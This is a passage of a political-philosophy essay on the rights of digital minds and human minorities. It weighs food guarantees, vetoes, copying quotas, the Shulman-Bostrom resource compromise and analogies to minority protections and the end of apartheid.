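A more practical difficulty is that both sides can appeal to loyalty. If humans may favor humans for being human, digital minds may presumably favor digital minds, and they would have most of the votes. Williams gives a digital judge no reason to uphold the food guarantee, even though he gives humans a reason to defend it.

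Shulman and Bostrom consider loyalty to a community instead of a species. They observe that this would include AI systems that work as administrators, advisers or assistants, since people may have closer ties to them than to strangers on the other side of the world. Community loyalty is more useful to a human minority than species loyalty because digital neighbors would have a reason to care about the humans too, but it cannot justify excluding those neighbors from political life.

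### A minority with expensive needs

Shulman and Bostrom compare humans to others whom society protects at some expense, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. British monarchs have kept their palaces and a public income, but none has refused assent to a bill since 1708. The public would probably be less willing to support a monarch who vetoed labor laws.

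Mathers defends unequal support by comparing it to disability benefits, which many countries pay even though other citizens cannot claim them. Few people consider this unfair. If a human needs more than a digital mind does to stay alive, a larger basic income for humans need not be discrimination either. This seems right in principle, but disability benefits take a modest part of a state's budget, whereas human needs might take nearly all the energy in the early years of a digital supermajority.

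A digital taxpayer might also say that staying biological is a choice. If uploading became safe and cheap, a human who refused it but still wanted public support would look a bit like someone who demands public money for champagne. But a person who thinks an upload is only a copy would regard the procedure as death followed by replacement, and a state should not require anyone to accept that in order to eat.

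In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the political philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes two kinds of minority rights. *External protections* shield a group from the decisions of the larger society, while *internal restrictions* limit the freedom of the group's own members. He defends many external protections, such as land reserves and language rights, because without them the majority can outvote or outbid a minority for things the minority depends on. He mostly opposes internal restrictions. He also requires external protections to make groups more equal, and gives apartheid as an example of a minority using its claim to protection to dominate everyone else.

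The food guarantee fits Kymlicka's idea of an external protection well, since humans could easily be outbid for farmland and energy. The labor-law veto mainly restricts outsiders. To defend it on his terms, humans would have to show that they would be vulnerable without it, and they could not do so for most labor laws.

### Prior claims and debts to creators

Humans were here first, and they will have planned their lives around existing property and pensions. A seventy-year-old who retired because she was promised a pension cannot go back and save more. Governments often respect such expectations by letting current pensioners keep their old terms when the law changes. This supports a guarantee for everyone alive during the transition, but it is a much weaker reason to extend the guarantee to people born two centuries later.

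Expectations also carry less weight if they rest on an injustice. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, it paid £20 million to slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. If humans had grown rich on unpaid digital labor, digital citizens could make a similar complaint about human pensions.

A claim that was once just may become unjust when circumstances change. In a 1992 article, Jeremy Waldron imagined several groups on a savanna, each with its own water hole. If all the holes but one dry up, he argued, the group that holds the last one can no longer keep it to itself. Human farmland might be like the last water hole once billions of digital minds need power. But a drought is nobody's fault, whereas people or digital minds would have caused this shortage by making too many copies. The copies did not choose to exist, so humans could fairly ask those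 who made them to bear the burden first.

Humans might instead say that digital minds owe them something for creating them. The philosopher Jane English argued in 1979 that grown children owe their parents no repayment, although affection between them can create duties. People who disagree usually have loving parents in mind. Bradley and Saad point out that Emma's makers created her for their own purposes, knowing they would harm her. If there is a debt in that case, the makers seem to owe it to Emma.

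Most humans would not have created any digital minds, so a farmer in Malawi has no better claim than a digital mind to credit for an engineer's work. By Madison's reasoning, digital minds would still owe something for the human writing they learned from. That debt might justify a contribution towards people's food, but not a veto, just as raising a child doesn't entitle parents to decide whom the child marries.

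### Rules that humans would accept for themselves

Shulman and Bostrom's defense of limits on copying, described earlier, rests on whether we would accept the same rule for humans in the same position. This test also applies to food and labor law. Suppose most people acquired a genetic change that let them live on sunlight, while a small minority still needed bread. Most of us would expect the majority to keep some land under wheat, even if it had other uses for the land. But hardly anyone would think the minority should also have a veto over the majority's marriages and working hours.

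Limits on copying would be fair by this test only if they were no stricter than their purpose required. A quota that kept the food system solvent would pass. A quota that kept the digital population small so that humans could keep ruling it probably would not, unless humans would accept the same reason for limiting the size of their own families.

### The 99.99% compromise

A *super-beneficiary* is a being that gains far more well-being from a given amount of resources than a human does. The idea goes back to the "utility monster" that the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds might be super-beneficiaries. For example, they could run fast enough to experience many years of life in one calendar year, or never tire of their pleasures. Mathers notes that rapid copying, one of the nine, shows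 only that digital minds could be numerous, not that each would use resources more efficiently.

If super-beneficiaries exist, feeding humans means giving up a great deal of well-being elsewhere. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, shows how hard it is to avoid the conclusion that all humans should be replaced if only well-being matters. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could support ten digital minds, each with 100 times as much well-being. Replacing one human with those ten raises both total and average well-being, and so does every further replacement until no humans are left. Giving extra weight to the worse off doesn't change this result, because ten very happy minds still count for more than one happy human.

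Hong's solution is to give extra weight to worse-off groups as well. In one version, the value of an outcome is the square root of humans' total well-being plus the square root of digital minds' total well-being. If digital minds turn resources into well-being *k* times as efficiently as humans, the best share for humans is

*x* = 1 / (1 + *k*)

With square roots, the human share is about 0.1% when *k* is 1,000 and 0.01% when *k* is 10,000. If the formula uses logarithms instead, humans should get half of everything, however efficient digital minds are. The theory therefore gives a reason to keep some resources for humans but does not settle how much. The amount also depends on which groups count, a question Hong does not fully answer. If a hundred designs of digital mind each counted as a group, the human share in the logarithmic version would fall from half to about 1%.

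Shulman and Bostrom use a different argument to reach a share of 0.01%. They think that humans might find this share at least 90% as good as having everything, and that a utilitarian would find the other 99.99% almost as good as the whole.

Both sides have reason to agree to this while neither knows who will win. Let *p* be the probability that humans would otherwise end up with everything, and 1 − *p* the probability that digital minds would. Count getting everything as 1 and getting nothing as 0. Humans can expect *p* without a deal and 0.9 with one. The digital side can expect 1 − *p* without a deal and 0.9999 with one. Both prefer the deal if

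0.0001 < *p* < 0.9

Mathers objects that Shulman and Bostrom never explain why 0.01% of resources would be 90% as good for humans as having everything. Presumably they think that extra wealth does little for people who are already extremely rich, but Bostrom had suggested in an earlier paper that future humans might find expensive new ways to live much better. If 0.01% were only 30% as good as everything, humans should accept the deal only when *p*, their chance of getting everything without it, was below 0.3, which still leaves plenty of room for agreement. The lower limit on *p* is the more serious problem. Once digital minds held most votes, offices and weapons, *p* could easily fall below one in 10,000, and the digital minds would then have no selfish reason to make or keep the deal.

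It is less clear whether the digital minds would be wrong to break the bargain. Shulman and Bostrom recognize that a bargain can be attractive beforehand and still be impermissible to carry out. Most of the digital minds living under this one would not have existed when someone agreed to it on their behalf. Even a 0.01% share for humans can be large. In the earlier energy example, the human share would be enough to run about a trillion digital minds.

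Existing digital minds might have a complaint about entrenched human privileges, though minds that nobody ever creates arguably do not. Shulman and Bostrom expect that market pressure could lead owners to frequently erase "obsolete" digital minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. A weeks-old mind that could live for centuries has a strong claim to the energy it needs to keep running. Storing such minds instead of deleting them would weaken the complaint, since they could resume later. A fair version of the compromise should probably fund that storage before human luxuries.

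What humans do with their share should also matter. Bostrom and Shulman suggest several possible minimums for humanity, and say the case is weaker for larger ones. The most modest is a fantastically good life for everyone. The largest would give existing humanity control of a significant fraction of all accessible resources and wealth, such as 10%. Need could justify giving humans food and medicine, but it could hardly justify giving them a share that large.

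### When protection becomes rule over others

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favoring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. The two have uncomfortable similarities. People would hold the privilege by birth, outsiders could not acquire it, and those who wrote the rule would benefit from it. White minorities in southern Africa also said they needed protection from the majority.

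Biological humans and digital minds also differ in ways that races do not. Only the humans need food, and digital minds could double their numbers in a month. But each difference justifies only the unequal treatment that it explains. The cost of keeping a body alive can justify a food guarantee, and fast copying can justify a quota on copies, but neither justifies letting humans decide a digital worker's hours.

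South Africans drew a similar line when they negotiated the end of apartheid. The governing National Party wanted permanent power-sharing, which would have given the white minority close to a veto. The African National Congress refused. In 1992 Joe Slovo, a leader of the allied Communist Party, proposed a "sunset clause" under which the parties would share power for a fixed period and the new state would honor civil servants' pensions. The interim constitution of 1993 provided for a coalition government for up to five years, and the permanent constitution dropped that requirement but protected everyone's property. The majority agreed to protect white people's pensions and property, but not to give them a lasting veto over its government. Many South Africans think even this was too generous, given how the minority had acquired its land.

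It is reasonable to call a protection unjust if its holders can use it to decide matters in which others have much more at stake. By this test, humans could justly have a guarantee of food, but not control over digital minds' families. A human veto over labor law could also keep an unjust law in force, as Calhoun wanted his proposed veto to preserve slavery.

Copying is the hard case because both sides have a great deal at stake. A law that let every digital mind make a thousand copies would concern how digital minds reproduce, but it could also use up the energy that humans live on. It would be fairer to reserve humans' supply before any other use and let digital minds decide how many copies the remainder could support than to give humans a veto over all such laws. Humans' case for controlling anyone else's reproduction weakens as their own food becomes more secure.

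Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think disputes like this call for new principles. In their view, artificial persons would be free and equal citizens entitled to full political enfranchisement, but they doubt that such persons should have exactly the same rights as humans. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* makes the related criticism that Bostrom and Shulman's list is too conservative and too anthropomorphic.

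Finding the new principles would be difficult. Rawls asked people to choose rules for society as if they did not know what position they would occupy in it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that humans can imagine an artificial person's position well enough to do this. An AI system that had learned from a vast amount of human writing might understand our position much better than we understood its own. Digital minds might therefore be better than humans at drafting terms fair to both, though humans would have to trust them to try to be fair.

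Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also ask whether humans and artificial persons should share a constitution or live under separate ones and deal with each other more like two peoples. Separate constitutions would remove the need for a human veto over digital labor law, because each group would write its own. But both groups would still draw on the same land, energy and air, so they would need common rules for those, and humans would still need a guarantee the majority could not repeal.
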